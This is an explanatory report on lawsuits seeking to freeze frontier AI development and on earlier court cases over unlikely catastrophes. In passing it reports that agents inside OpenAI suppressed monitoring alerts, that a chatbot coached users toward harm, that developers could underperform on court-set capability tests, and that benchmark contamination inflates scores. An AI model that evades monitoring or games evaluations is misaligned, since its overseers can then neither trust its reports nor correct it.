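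Another lawsuit objects to AI companies deciding the pace of development among themselves. In September, Anthropic's Amodei called for an industry-wide slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI (as SpaceXSI was then known) and Google DeepMind publicly agreed. Six days later, four paying subscribers sued the companies in federal court (Los Angeles Times, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow development, which would make subscriptions to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini less valuable.

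Amodei had foreseen the problem and suggested that the government grant a narrow antitrust waiver for safety discussions. Altman replied that companies didn't need to wait for one.

A court-ordered freeze would avoid much of this antitrust risk, because a company that obeys a judge's order is not making an agreement with its rivals. It might even suit a company that wanted to slow down but feared falling behind. A settlement in which all five defendants accepted the same limits would be legally riskier, because subscribers could call it another agreement to slow down.

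### Free speech

The companies could argue that building and releasing a language model is speech protected by the First Amendment. Federal appeals courts have treated computer code as protected expression, and an order forbidding a model's release would also stop users from reading the text it would produce. American courts are especially suspicious of orders that block speech in advance.

The plaintiffs could reply that the order targets what the systems can do, not what they express. In 2001, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, a federal appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs because the order targeted the program's function. Breaking into a database, as an AI agent might, is easier to describe as conduct than writing an essay, as a chatbot does. In May 2025, at an early stage of a suit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida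 declined to hold that the words of a Character.AI chatbot were protected speech.

Even if the judge treated the freeze as a limit on conduct with some effect on speech, its breadth would be a problem. The US Supreme Court held in *Madsen v. Women's Health Center* (1994) that an injunction of this kind may burden no more speech than necessary. A ban on all more capable models would include a model that was better only at translation or poetry. The plaintiffs could lower this risk by asking for limits on particular capabilities, such as hacking, but that order would no longer freeze development as a whole.

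The companies might also use California's anti-SLAPP law, which lets a defendant seek early dismissal of a suit aimed at its speech. Such a motion usually halts discovery, one of the main things the nonprofits would gain from continuing the case. The nonprofits could answer that the law exempts many suits brought solely in the public interest, and that they are using the executives' words as evidence, not suing over them.

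### What would "more capable" mean?

A company that disobeys an injunction can face contempt penalties, so the order must be clear about what it prohibits. A limit such as "more capable than your best system on 12 November 2026" leaves a lot unspecified, even though it sounds clear.

Models can improve in different ways. A new one may be better at programming and worse at medical questions, or equally good but much cheaper, which lets a customer run many more copies. A company can also make an old model more effective by giving it better tools or more time to work, without new training. The judge would have to choose the tests, and the companies would have a reason to do badly on them. A fixed set of tests would also miss abilities nobody had thought to measure.

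The starting point is also uncertain, because companies often have stronger models internally than on the market. If the best internal model sets the limit, a company could release that model and still comply, but if the best public model does, the company might already be in breach on the day the order took effect.

An order that covers development also has to define when development starts. Developers often can't be sure what a model can do until they have trained it, so a company could break the order by accident. Research on making models safer can also make them more useful, so a strict freeze might stop some of it. The plaintiffs could ask for an exception for safety work, but the court would then have to decide which experiments qualified.

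The proposed ban on autonomous AI research has a similar problem. The plaintiffs worry about companies using their own models to develop the next ones without human intervention, which CBS News describes in *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*. But engineers already use AI to write code and run experiments, so a judge would have to decide how much a person must review before the AI is no longer directing the work. A company could satisfy a loose rule by having someone click "approve".

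An order is still possible. Judges regularly appoint experts to monitor complicated companies, and an expert here could inspect training records and require notice before large training runs. A limit on the computing power used for training would be easier to check than a limit on capability, although it would miss improvements from better methods. EconoTimes' description of the White House accord suggests that the companies have already accepted outside checks on models during training, but they have not accepted a judge who can punish them for the results.

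### Hunt's suit in Hawaii

In 2025, Tam Hunt, a lawyer and writer, sued OpenAI on his own in federal court in Hawaii and asked for an order barring ChatGPT. In his Scientific American article *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, he described four claims, including one that the company's AI systems were defectively designed products. He argued that Hawaii faced special risks because it was isolated, depended on a few industries, and had a language and culture that AI might misuse.

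OpenAI's defence included the political question doctrine, under which federal courts leave some issues to Congress and the president. The Supreme Court has applied it to matters such as foreign policy, impeachment procedure and partisan election maps. The doctrine would not normally block a product liability suit between private parties, since judges routinely decide whether products are defective. It is a better fit for a request to take a general-purpose technology away from a whole state.

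Hunt helped OpenAI make this argument when he wrote that he was "not comfortable" leaving such decisions to the president or Congress, which he said had done nothing to regulate AI. His complaint is understandable, but a judge could take it as an admission that the elected branches should decide. Weissman's argument that the 2026 suit only asks a court to apply existing law is safer for the nonprofits.

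His suit did not take ChatGPT off the market in Hawaii. He also lacked some of the nonprofits' advantages, including the Aetna precedent on standing and a year of well-documented incidents. In federal court, fear of future job losses or cultural damage is a weak basis for standing.

### What attorneys general don't have to prove

State attorneys general have made the other requests to limit AI development. The table shows how they differ from the private suits.

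| Plaintiff | Defendants | Grounds | Order sought | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tam Hunt (2025) | OpenAI | Defective design and three other claims | Bar on ChatGPT | No bar in force |
| Florida (June 2026) | OpenAI and Altman | Unfair trade practices, nuisance, breach of duty of care | Since September, no new models without outside oversight | Motion pending on 12 November 2026 |
| Eight states (October 2026) | OpenAI | ChatGPT's harm to users | No self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure they are aligned with human values | No ruling reported by 17 November 2026 |
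| Four nonprofits (12 November 2026) | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXSI | UCL, based mainly on nuisance | No more capable models and no autonomous AI research into them | No ruling on 13 November 2026 |
| California (16 November 2026) | OpenAI | UCL and nuisance | Changes to its practices and surrender of profits | Newly filed |

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued in a state court in Highlands County. His complaint relies on a section of the state's consumer protection law that lets a judge place reasonable restrictions on a defendant's future business. Uthmeier doesn't have to show that Florida lost money, and his counterparts in California don't have to meet Proposition 64's test either. Because an attorney general represents the public, he also doesn't need the special injury that a private person must show to sue over a public nuisance.

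The state also has advantages over private plaintiffs after a case begins. California courts, like federal ones, require a private plaintiff who wins a preliminary injunction to post a bond, but the state is exempt. The bond for a freeze on five of the largest AI developers could be far more than a charity can afford. If a California public agency shows that it will probably prove a breach of a law that specifically provides for injunctions, the judge also presumes that delay would harm the public more than the order would harm the defendant. The nonprofits don't get this presumption. Athrappully and Nagle both report that the nonprofits want an immediate injunction, but to get one before trial they would have to file a separate motion.

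A state still has to prove that the company broke the law and that the order fits the violation. This could be a problem for Florida. *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, says Uthmeier asked in June for limits on the collection of children's data, an end to claims that ChatGPT was safe, and a finding that marketing and selling ChatGPT was a nuisance. OpenAI could argue that an order on all new models has little to do with a case about children using an existing chatbot. The eight states face the same objection, since Reuters described their suits as about a chatbot that coached users to harm themselves or others.

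Florida's request is easier to enforce than the nonprofits', because a court can check whether an outside overseer has approved a model without deciding how capable the model is. Its effect would depend largely on who chose the overseer and what standard the overseer applied. The eight states' condition is harder to enforce, since researchers have no agreed test of whether a model is aligned with human values. An order that let OpenAI proceed only once it could "ensure" alignment might in effect freeze development.

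After Florida filed its motion, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said that the company had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. He also said that states should pursue policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". OpenAI could cite the pause to argue that a court order is unnecessary. Judges are wary of this argument when a defendant stops only after being sued, because the defendant could resume once the case ends. Pusateri's objection to singling out OpenAI doesn't apply to the nonprofits' case, because they sued several companies.

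Bonta's suit is the closest to the nonprofits' case in its legal theory, but it rests more on what OpenAI did and told the public. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes his office calling the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. He blames a culture that put growth ahead of safety. The Associated Press reports that he also accuses OpenAI of making deceptive promises about security, and cites the company's own disclosure that agents inside it had suppressed monitoring alerts. A judge can rule on those claims by looking at past events, without having to predict a catastrophe.

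Because both suits are in the San Francisco Superior Court and use the same statute, one judge could handle them together. If Bonta won a ruling that unsafe AI testing is a public nuisance, the nonprofits could use it against the other four companies, though they would still have to prove what each company had done. The companies could argue that the freeze the nonprofits want is unnecessary because the state is already protecting the public. That argument is strongest for OpenAI, because Bonta has not sued the others.

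## How have courts treated earlier lawsuits over unlikely catastrophes?

Before the November 2026 suit against the AI companies, people had asked judges to stop other technologies because of a small chance of disaster. Most lost on procedural grounds, so judges have said little about how to weigh a tiny chance of an enormous loss. The plaintiffs in a 1985 case about engineered bacteria did better, because a government agency had not done the environmental review the law required.

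### The Large Hadron Collider

In March 2008 two men sued in federal court in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a 27-kilometre ring near Geneva in which physicists smash beams of particles together. CERN, an intergovernmental organisation that then had 20 European member states, built and runs the collider. Scientific American's *Judge scraps lawsuit over Large Hadron Collider* describes the men as Walter Wagner, a retired radiation safety officer, and Luis Sancho, a Spanish science writer. They feared that the collisions might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth, or a "strangelet", a lump of exotic matter that would convert the planet into more of itself. They also feared that a magnetic monopole, a hypothetical particle, might set off a runaway reaction.

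Suing CERN was difficult because treaties protect it from lawsuits in Switzerland and France. *The Black Hole Case* (Eric Johnson, 2009) reports that a Swiss court dismissed a similar suit for that reason, and that the European Court of Human Rights refused an interim order in a short email without explanation. Wagner and Sancho therefore relied on the US government's part in the project. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental impact of "major Federal actions" before going ahead. The plaintiffs argued that the agencies that helped pay for the collider should have done such a study.

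Judge Helen Gillmor of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed the case, *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy* (2008), on 26 September 2008. In her order, she considered how much the United States had paid and how much control it had. It had contributed $531 million, less than 10% of the construction cost, and earlier courts had found a 10% share too little to make a project federal. The United States also had no vote on CERN's council. At the hearing, the plaintiffs disputed the government's account of its control but offered no substantive written evidence.

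Gillmor did not decide whether the collider was dangerous or whether the plaintiffs had standing. She wrote that the debate among scientists was "of concern to more than just the physicists", but that Congress had not passed NEPA to let people have that debate in court.

She did consider an amicus brief from three physicists, Sheldon Glashow, Frank Wilczek and Richard Wilson. She had first refused it because nothing in the filing showed that they had been involved. They then submitted affidavits, and she accepted the brief on the day she ruled.

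Wagner appealed and lost again, for a different reason, in August 2010, when the collider had already been running for months. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that he had no standing to sue because he had not shown a "credible threat of harm", according to Symmetry's *LHC lawsuit dismissed by US court* (2010). The judges wrote that he had alleged at most "potential adverse consequences". They added that the US government's failure to write an impact statement would not cause the destruction of the Earth.

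The appeal ruling is more discouraging for later plaintiffs than Gillmor's. Her reasoning would not block a suit over a project that the United States largely paid for and controlled, but the Ninth Circuit's would block a suit by anyone whose fear a judge considered speculative. The Ninth Circuit's ruling is unpublished, however, so it does not bind later panels of that court.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court addressed the problem more directly in February 2010, when it rejected a complaint from another opponent of the collider. It held that someone who fears a catastrophe must explain coherently how it could happen, however large the feared loss. General distrust of established physics was not enough. The judges reasoned that otherwise people could block any research project by inventing a warning to fit it.

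### The engineered bacteria

NEPA had worked much better for the Foundation on Economic Trends, a group run by the activist Jeremy Rifkin. Some bacteria that live on leaves help frost form. Steven Lindow and Nickolas Panopoulos, scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, had removed the gene responsible and wanted to spray the altered bacteria on a field of crops. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal agency that set the safety rules for such work, had originally banned the deliberate release of engineered organisms, but it later allowed exceptions and approved this experiment in 1983.

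Rifkin's group and others sued. In May 1984 a federal trial judge in Washington found that NIH had not done the review that NEPA requires before changing its rules, approving releases case by case and approving the Berkeley test, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary, *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1984). He stopped the experiment and barred NIH from approving any others.

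In February 1985, the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, held that NIH had not adequately assessed whether the release needed a full impact statement (ELR, *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler*, 1985). NIH had stated briefly that few of the bacteria would travel and that those few would struggle to survive, but it had not discussed what the survivors might do. The judges kept the trial judge's order against the Berkeley experiment but lifted the ban on other approvals.

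The judges' order lasted only until NIH did a proper assessment, and they did not find that the bacteria were dangerous. In March 1986 another judge rejected the same group's challenge to an Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) permit for testing altered bacteria, finding that the permit complied with the pesticide statute, according to ELR's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Thomas* (1986). Scientists sprayed the bacteria outdoors in April 1987, and nobody reported any environmental damage. The suit had delayed the experiment by about three years and made the government examine it more carefully.

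### When is a small risk enough to sue?

NEPA didn't help Wagner on appeal because he couldn't show an injury. The D.C. Circuit had been more generous four years earlier in a case about methyl bromide, a pesticide gas that damages the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol, a treaty, required developed countries to stop making methyl bromide by 2005 except for uses that its members agreed were critical. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, argued that an EPA rule allowed too much new production for those uses.

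To have standing, NRDC had to show that at least one of its members was at risk. Its expert estimated that the production would cause more than 10 deaths and more than 2,000 cases of nonfatal skin cancer. The judges first dismissed the case because they thought the yearly risk to each member was trivial. They changed their minds after EPA's expert told them that a yearly figure was not practical and a lifetime figure was more appropriate. The revised opinion, the D.C. Circuit's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), put the lifetime risk of nonfatal skin cancer at 1 in 129,000 on EPA's figures, or 1 in 200,000 on the industry's. NRDC had nearly half a million members, so two to four of them would probably get skin cancer because of the rule, which was enough for standing.

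This reasoning is hard to apply to a catastrophe. Suppose an experiment has a 1 in 129,000 chance of killing everyone. The expected number of deaths among half a million members is again about four, but the actual number will almost certainly be zero. NRDC could say that some of its members would almost certainly be hurt, though it couldn't say which ones. A group that fears extinction can't make that claim, because either all of its members will be hurt or none will, and probably none will.

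The judges also warned that plaintiffs could present any speculative injury as an increased risk, and they declined to say whether a numerical test was the right approach. Other appeals courts disagreed about whether any real increase in risk was enough. In 2007 the D.C. Circuit narrowed its own approach in a case over a rule on tyre-pressure monitors, brought by Public Citizen, which is now one of the plaintiffs suing the AI companies. A group now has to show both a substantial increase in risk and a substantial chance that the harm will happen. The Supreme Court held in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013) that a future injury must be "certainly impending", though it acknowledged that it had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk".

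### Why the bacteria case succeeded

Rifkin's group could point to a statute that required a federal agency to take specific steps before it approved the release. The judges could see from NIH's paperwork that the agency had barely considered whether the bacteria might spread. They didn't need to know how likely the bacteria were to survive or what harm they could do.

Wagner and Sancho used the same statute, but CERN made the decisions and owed no duty under it. NRDC had standing to sue a federal agency under a statute, but it lost because the limits it accused EPA of ignoring came from side agreements that the treaty's members had reached after the United States joined. The judges held that those agreements were political commitments that no US court could enforce.

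A private company that develops a technology without federal money or a federal permit has no duty under NEPA, which is one reason the nonprofits suing AI companies had to rely on nuisance and unfair competition. Plaintiffs who can challenge a federal approval now have a harder task than Rifkin did. In *Monsanto v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010), about genetically engineered alfalfa, the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs who prove a NEPA violation must still meet the ordinary test for an injunction. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Court told judges to defer substantially to agencies on how much environmental review is enough.

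### Judging a safety assessment without judging the science

Johnson wrote about the collider because no court had reached the central question of what a judge should do about a danger she cannot evaluate herself. The main safety paper was so technical that a CERN physicist doubted whether physicists from other fields could follow it. Choosing between expert witnesses would not help much, since almost every qualified physicist either depended on the field or feared the machine. Johnson thought judges who avoided such cases would leave scientists free to decide what risks everyone else should take. But judges who granted an injunction whenever the science was too hard for them to evaluate would let anyone stop complicated research.

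His solution was for the judge to estimate how likely the safety assessment was to be wrong. He suggested four things to examine.

- **The theory.** A judge can ask how old the underlying science is and how often it changes. In 1999 physicists said that colliders were too weak to make black holes. Two years later, new theories suggested that the Large Hadron Collider might make them. CERN then argued that any black holes would evaporate, but stopped relying on that argument after a leading theorist questioned it. In 2008 its case rested partly on observations of eight white dwarf stars.
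- **The work.** Even good scientists miscalculate or leave something out. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb expected a yield of five megatons and got fifteen, because they had ignored how one form of lithium would react.
- **The group.** Members of a close-knit profession may keep their doubts to themselves. Discovery and testimony could show whether anyone had done so.
- **The interests.** Every author of the two main papers on black holes at the collider had a link to CERN. Johnson thought that a drug company that relied on such a review would face a scandal.

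The second point has a mathematical side, which Johnson took from the philosophers Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg. An expert's estimate is only the chance of disaster if the expert's argument is sound. The full chance of a disaster X, given an argument A, is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

P(A) is the chance that the argument is sound, and P(X | A) is the chance of disaster if it is. The other two terms cover the case where the argument is flawed. Suppose a paper puts the risk at one in a billion, one such paper in a thousand has a serious error, and the risk would be one in 10,000 if this paper had one. The second half of the sum is then one in ten million, a hundred times the published figure, so most of the total risk comes from the chance that the paper is wrong.

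Johnson also used an earlier dispute to show how scientists' tolerance for risk may differ from the public's. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York, four physicists reviewed its safety, including Wilczek, who later signed the amicus brief in Hawaii. Under one set of assumptions, they put the chance of catastrophe below one in 5,000 and called that a comfortable margin. They revised their paper after the physicist Adrian Kent pointed out problems with the analysis.

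Judges already know how to question witnesses about their motives and mistakes, which makes Johnson's method practical. Its weakness is that bias and error give a judge reason to discount an assurance but don't show how much danger remains. Nearly all advanced research depends on experts with a stake in it, so a judge who applied the method strictly could find grounds to stop a lot of harmless work. Johnson recognised part of this problem and warned that too much scepticism would discredit all science. He didn't say whether a judge should stop the collider, and he thought the odds of disaster were slim.

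The method might give a different result for AI companies. CERN's scientists insisted that their machine was safe, while several heads of AI companies have said publicly that their technology could be catastrophic. A judge would therefore have less need to look for hidden doubts, but would still have to decide whether the executives' estimates were sound.

### A formula for injunctions

Judge Richard Posner offered a more mathematical way to decide in *American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products* (1986), a dispute between a maker of surgical staplers and its distributor. A judge who rules on a preliminary injunction may make one of two mistakes. She may refuse it to a plaintiff who later wins, or grant it against a defendant who later wins. Posner proposed that she choose the mistake with the lower expected cost, so she should grant the injunction if

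P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd.

P is the probability that the plaintiff will win at trial. Hp is the irreparable harm the plaintiff will suffer before the trial ends if the judge refuses the injunction, and Hd is the irreparable harm the defendant will suffer in that time if she grants it. In an ordinary case, a plaintiff with a 60% chance of winning who stands to lose $10 million should get an injunction that would cost the defendant $12 million, because 60% of $10 million ($6 million) is more than 40% of $12 million ($4.8 million).

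The probability of a disaster is part of Hp, not P, because a possible harm counts only in proportion to its chance of happening. Suppose residents sue a laboratory over an experiment that they say could kill everyone on Earth. P, their chance of winning, is 5%, and a delay would cost the laboratory $1 billion, so the right-hand side is $950 million. One economist values the eight billion lives at $100 quadrillion in total, or $12.5 million each. Another also counts future generations, which makes the loss a thousand times larger.

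| Chance of disaster before the trial ends | Value of the loss | Hp | P × Hp | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | $100 quadrillion | $1 billion | $50 million | Refuse |
| 1 in 1 million | $100 quadrillion | $100 billion | $5 billion | Grant |
| 1 in 100 million | $100 quintillion | $1 trillion | $50 billion | Grant |

On the second economist's figures, the residents should get the injunction even if their chance of winning were only about one in a thousand. If the loss were infinite, any chance above zero would be enough. The strength of the legal case then hardly matters, and the result depends on the probability of catastrophe, which nobody can measure, and the value placed on the loss, which is disputed.

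Posner ran into this problem when he later estimated whether the New York collider was worth running. He valued human extinction at $600 trillion, assumed a one-in-ten-million chance of it each year, and found that the project would lose $100 million overall. Johnson changed two of the inputs to figures he considered just as reasonable and got a gain of $1.1 billion.

A defendant laboratory could also claim that its research might prevent a pandemic, or that if it stopped, a less careful rival would get there first. Both sides of the formula would then contain a tiny probability of an enormous loss, and the formula would give the judge little guidance.

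### Should the harm have to be likely?

Under the *Winter* test, federal judges can grant a preliminary injunction only if irreparable harm is likely. The test comes from a case in which environmentalists wanted to limit the Navy's use of sonar in training off California because it might injure whales. The Ninth Circuit had said that a plaintiff with a strong case needed to show only a possibility of irreparable harm, but the Supreme Court called that standard too lenient. A one in a million disaster fails the test, so the judge never multiplies its probability by its size.

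The requirement can produce odd results. A plaintiff who will almost certainly lose a historic building can satisfy it, while one who proves a 2% chance of an accident that would kill a million people may not, although the expected toll is 20,000 deaths. The usual reason to make people wait is that they can collect damages later, but that wouldn't work after a large enough catastrophe, because the company couldn't pay and everyone with a claim might be dead.

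Johnson found support for a more cautious approach in *Harris Stanley Coal & Land Co. v. Chesapeake & Ohio Railway* (1946). A railway in Kentucky wanted to stop a mine from removing the pillars of coal that held up a mountainside above its track. The trial judge refused because a landslide was unlikely to hit a passing train. The appeals court reversed him, writing that a "court of equity will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". But the mountain, the mine and the trains were all real, and the trial judge had found that some slipping was probable. The remaining uncertainty was mostly about timing, so the railway had better evidence than the collider's opponents did. The case is also much older than *Winter*.

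There are good reasons to keep requiring a minimum probability of harm. A preliminary injunction comes before the parties have tested most of the evidence, and anyone can describe a disaster so large that it outweighs its low probability. Without a minimum, a judge would have to take a poorly supported story about extinction more seriously than a well-documented threat to a town. Legislatures and regulators can also set a general limit on risk after hearing from everyone affected, whereas a judge hears from two sides about one project.

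Courts could take a middle position. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, dissenting in *Winter*, noted that courts had sometimes accepted a lower likelihood of harm when the plaintiff was very likely to win, and she did not think the majority had ended that practice. A judge could also treat exposure to a serious risk as the harm itself, much as the D.C. Circuit did for standing in the methyl bromide case, and require proof that the exposure is likely. The judge would still have to decide how large a risk counts as serious. A sensible test for mass deaths would probably set the minimum well below 50% but still require evidence of how the disaster could happen, as the German court did. A plaintiff with evidence of a 2% chance of such a disaster would pass that test, though the collider's opponents would have failed it.

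*Winter* binds only federal courts. California judges, who will decide the suit against the AI companies, weigh both the plaintiff's chance of winning and the harm each side would suffer before trial, and a stronger showing on one can make up for a weaker showing on the other. This test is closer to Posner's formula, but California's appeals courts have held that fear of what might happen, without evidence, is not enough for an injunction.

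## Why do safety groups file briefs in cases about disclosure laws and AI agents?

A judge who rules on training data or shopping software may also settle, without meaning to, what a state can require of a dangerous AI system or whom its victims can sue. Safety groups file briefs in such cases to influence the judges' reasoning while the stakes are still fairly low. LASST filed one on 22 July 2026 in *xAI v. Bonta*, in which Musk's AI company is challenging a California law on training data. The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November and had not ruled by 28 November.

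### xAI's three objections

The law, AB 2013, applies to anyone who offers a generative AI system to Californians, even for free. Since 1 January 2026, developers have had to post a "high-level summary" of their training data on their websites, including for models released as early as 2022. The summary must cover twelve topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, their approximate size, whether they contain copyrighted work or personal information, and whether the developer used synthetic data, which software generates for training. Popular AI reports that the law has no penalties of its own (*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, 2026). The state would probably enforce it through the Unfair Competition Law, the statute Bonta used against OpenAI.

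xAI sued on 29 December 2025 and soon asked for a preliminary injunction. Its broadest argument was about free speech. The First Amendment protects a right to stay silent, and xAI said California was forcing it to publish facts it would rather keep to itself. It also accused the state of targeting a viewpoint, because supporters of the bill had said that disclosure would help expose biased data. Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* (2026) quotes the company as calling the law "unconstitutional several times over".

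xAI also argued that California was taking its property. The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property without compensation, and the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that a trade secret can count as property. Much depends on whether the owner could reasonably expect secrecy when it developed the information. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law*, thinks the law's reach back to 2022 helps xAI here, since the company could not have known about the duty then. But OpenAI and Anthropic have already posted fairly general summaries. If the state accepts those, xAI will struggle to show that it has to reveal anything valuable.

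xAI also called the law too vague to follow because it does not define "dataset" or "data point" or specify how detailed a high-level summary should be.

Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on 4 March 2026. Long extracts from his order appear in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). On vagueness, he thought the twelve topics made the duty clear enough, and he noted that xAI had used the word "dataset" with ease throughout its own complaint. He accepted that datasets could qualify as trade secrets but found xAI's account of its own too general, according to Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic (2026), in *Trade Secrets 2026*. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his complaint about the company's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals". Being specific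 was difficult for xAI because describing a secret precisely can give it away, but courts often let companies file such details under seal.

The speech claim came closer to succeeding, though how close depended on which test Bernal applied. He found that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning it, which fell short of the likelihood an injunction requires.

### Three levels of First Amendment review

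Courts judge laws that compel speech by one of three tests. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, explain that the choice of test often decides the case. Two of the tests apply only to commercial speech, such as advertising, which has less protection than political or artistic speech. The more lenient of the two comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, and the Supreme Court let the state make him add that they might still owe court costs.

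| Test | What it covers | What the state must show | Likely effect on AI safety disclosure laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Most laws that dictate what someone says | A compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law | Most would probably fall |
| Intermediate scrutiny (*Central Hudson*) | Commercial speech that does not qualify for *Zauderer* | A substantial interest that the law directly advances, asking for no more than necessary | Some would survive, after longer and costlier litigation |
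| *Zauderer* | Factual, uncontroversial disclosures in commercial speech | A reasonable link to a substantial interest and no undue burden | Factual requirements would usually survive |

Bernal decided that AB 2013 probably regulates commercial speech, because the summaries help people choose between AI models. Someone who plans to rely on a model for medical questions might want to know whether its developer trained it on medical data. He was inclined to see the disclosures as factual and uncontroversial. But the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* outside cases about misleading advertising, so he applied *Central Hudson*. He did not decide whether the twelve topics cover more than consumers need.

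Safety groups care about this choice because the same tests would apply to laws about much greater dangers. SB 53, California's frontier AI law, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and disclose how they assess and reduce risks. New York's RAISE Act has similar requirements, and Illinois's SB 315 includes transparency measures. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that a broad free-speech ruling for xAI could endanger all three. A ruling on trade secrets would probably do less damage, at least to SB 53, which lets companies redact trade secrets.

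These laws may be harder to defend than AB 2013 because they require judgments as well as facts. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that required social media companies to report how they handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation. The court applied strict scrutiny because the law forced companies to give opinions on disputed political topics. In another case, it blocked a law that required online services to report the risks their products posed to children. A developer's assessment of whether its model could help someone build a weapon is more like that report than like a list of data sources.

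The state could reasonably answer that SB 53 largely requires developers to publish and describe their own policies, and the court suggested in *X Corp.* that a company's existing policies may be commercial speech. Still, California could win on AB 2013 and later lose part of SB 53.

### LASST's brief

The signatories of LASST's brief included Encode, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig, all of whom had opposed OpenAI's restructuring. They also included the Alliance for Secure AI and Heat Initiative, which later sued to freeze frontier AI development. Other signatories, such as an association of voice actors and a centre that campaigns against sexual exploitation, had little to do with catastrophic risk. All parties consented to the filing, so LASST did not need the court's permission.

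California had already won before Judge Bernal, but Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026) wanted the Ninth Circuit to do more than uphold that result. It asked the court to "clarify" that AB 2013, the state's disclosure law, survives under *Zauderer*. If the court ruled only that xAI's evidence was too thin, the law would stay in force for now, but the next AI company could still argue for a stricter test.

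xAI had quoted a Supreme Court opinion as defining commercial speech as speech that does no more than propose a commercial transaction. LASST pointed out that the opinion says commercial speech is "usually defined" that way. It argued that this definition came from cases about advertising, which companies publish by choice, and fits compelled disclosures badly. In *PhRMA v. Stolfi* (2025), a case about an Oregon drug-pricing law, the Ninth Circuit treated required information about a specific product as commercial speech. LASST compared AB 2013's summaries to ingredient lists and country-of-origin labels.

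xAI also argued that the summaries could not be commercial because it had no financial reason to publish them. LASST replied that a tobacco seller has no financial reason to mention health risks either. It distinguished *X Corp.* on the ground that AB 2013 asks what data a company used, and does not require opinions in the state's language. And it noted that xAI's lawyer had compared training data to ingredients in February, when arguing that the data was a trade secret.

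LASST asked the judges to depart from Bernal on the *Zauderer* test, and its legal argument is strongest here. In *CTIA v. Berkeley* (2019), the Ninth Circuit upheld a city's rule that phone shops warn customers about radiation limits, and held that *Zauderer* is not confined to misleading advertising. An ordinary three-judge panel generally has to follow that ruling. LASST then argued that the disclosures meet the test's conditions because dataset sizes and sources are facts and xAI writes the summary itself. The company can also add any context it likes. By contrast, the Ninth Circuit had rejected a required cancer warning about glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the risk.

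LASST argued that customers use the disclosed information to make decisions, disputing xAI's claim that the law served mere curiosity. A hospital or bank that uses an AI system may be liable for breaches of privacy or copyright, and a financial adviser may need to know whether an AI system was trained on confidential market information. LASST treated bias as a technical fault, such as when a traffic model trained only on weekday journeys predicts weekends badly.

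LASST also named public health, child safety and privacy as concerns. It cited research that found sexual abuse images in prominent training datasets, and noted that users can sometimes get models to reproduce private information from the training data.

These interests are serious, but their link to AB 2013 is sometimes weak. None of the twelve disclosure topics covers abuse images or material that might encourage suicide, and a developer that wrote "public internet data" might reveal nothing about either. LASST noted that legislative analyses mentioned abuse images, so that aim predates the lawsuit. The state could demand more detail, but that would increase the burden on developers and strengthen xAI's trade-secret claim.

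LASST argued that xAI had never explained how the law would burden it. AI companies already publish "model cards" describing their systems, and xAI had posted an AB 2013 disclosure without apparent harm. A recent deal had valued xAI at $250 billion. According to Popular AI, xAI said in its reply that competitors could use an incomplete list of its sources to work out which data to gather.

The brief's argument leaves out catastrophic risk, which makes sense because LASST wanted to persuade judges that AB 2013 is an ordinary consumer law. Benjamin Rashkovich, one of the two lawyers who signed it, was more open about LASST's wider purpose when he spoke to Transformer. He called transparency "the floor for AI governance, not the ceiling" and said the court's reasoning would shape every later AI regulation. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, another signatory, compared the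 case to an existential risk in that it had a low chance of a very bad result.

Other groups gave the judges reasons that LASST had not stressed. AI researchers joined the Center for AI and Digital Policy in arguing that keeping training data secret can conceal "benchmark contamination", according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026). This happens when a developer trains a model on the questions later used to test it, which inflates its scores. It could also matter for dangerous capabilities, since regulators and outsiders rely on tests to measure them.

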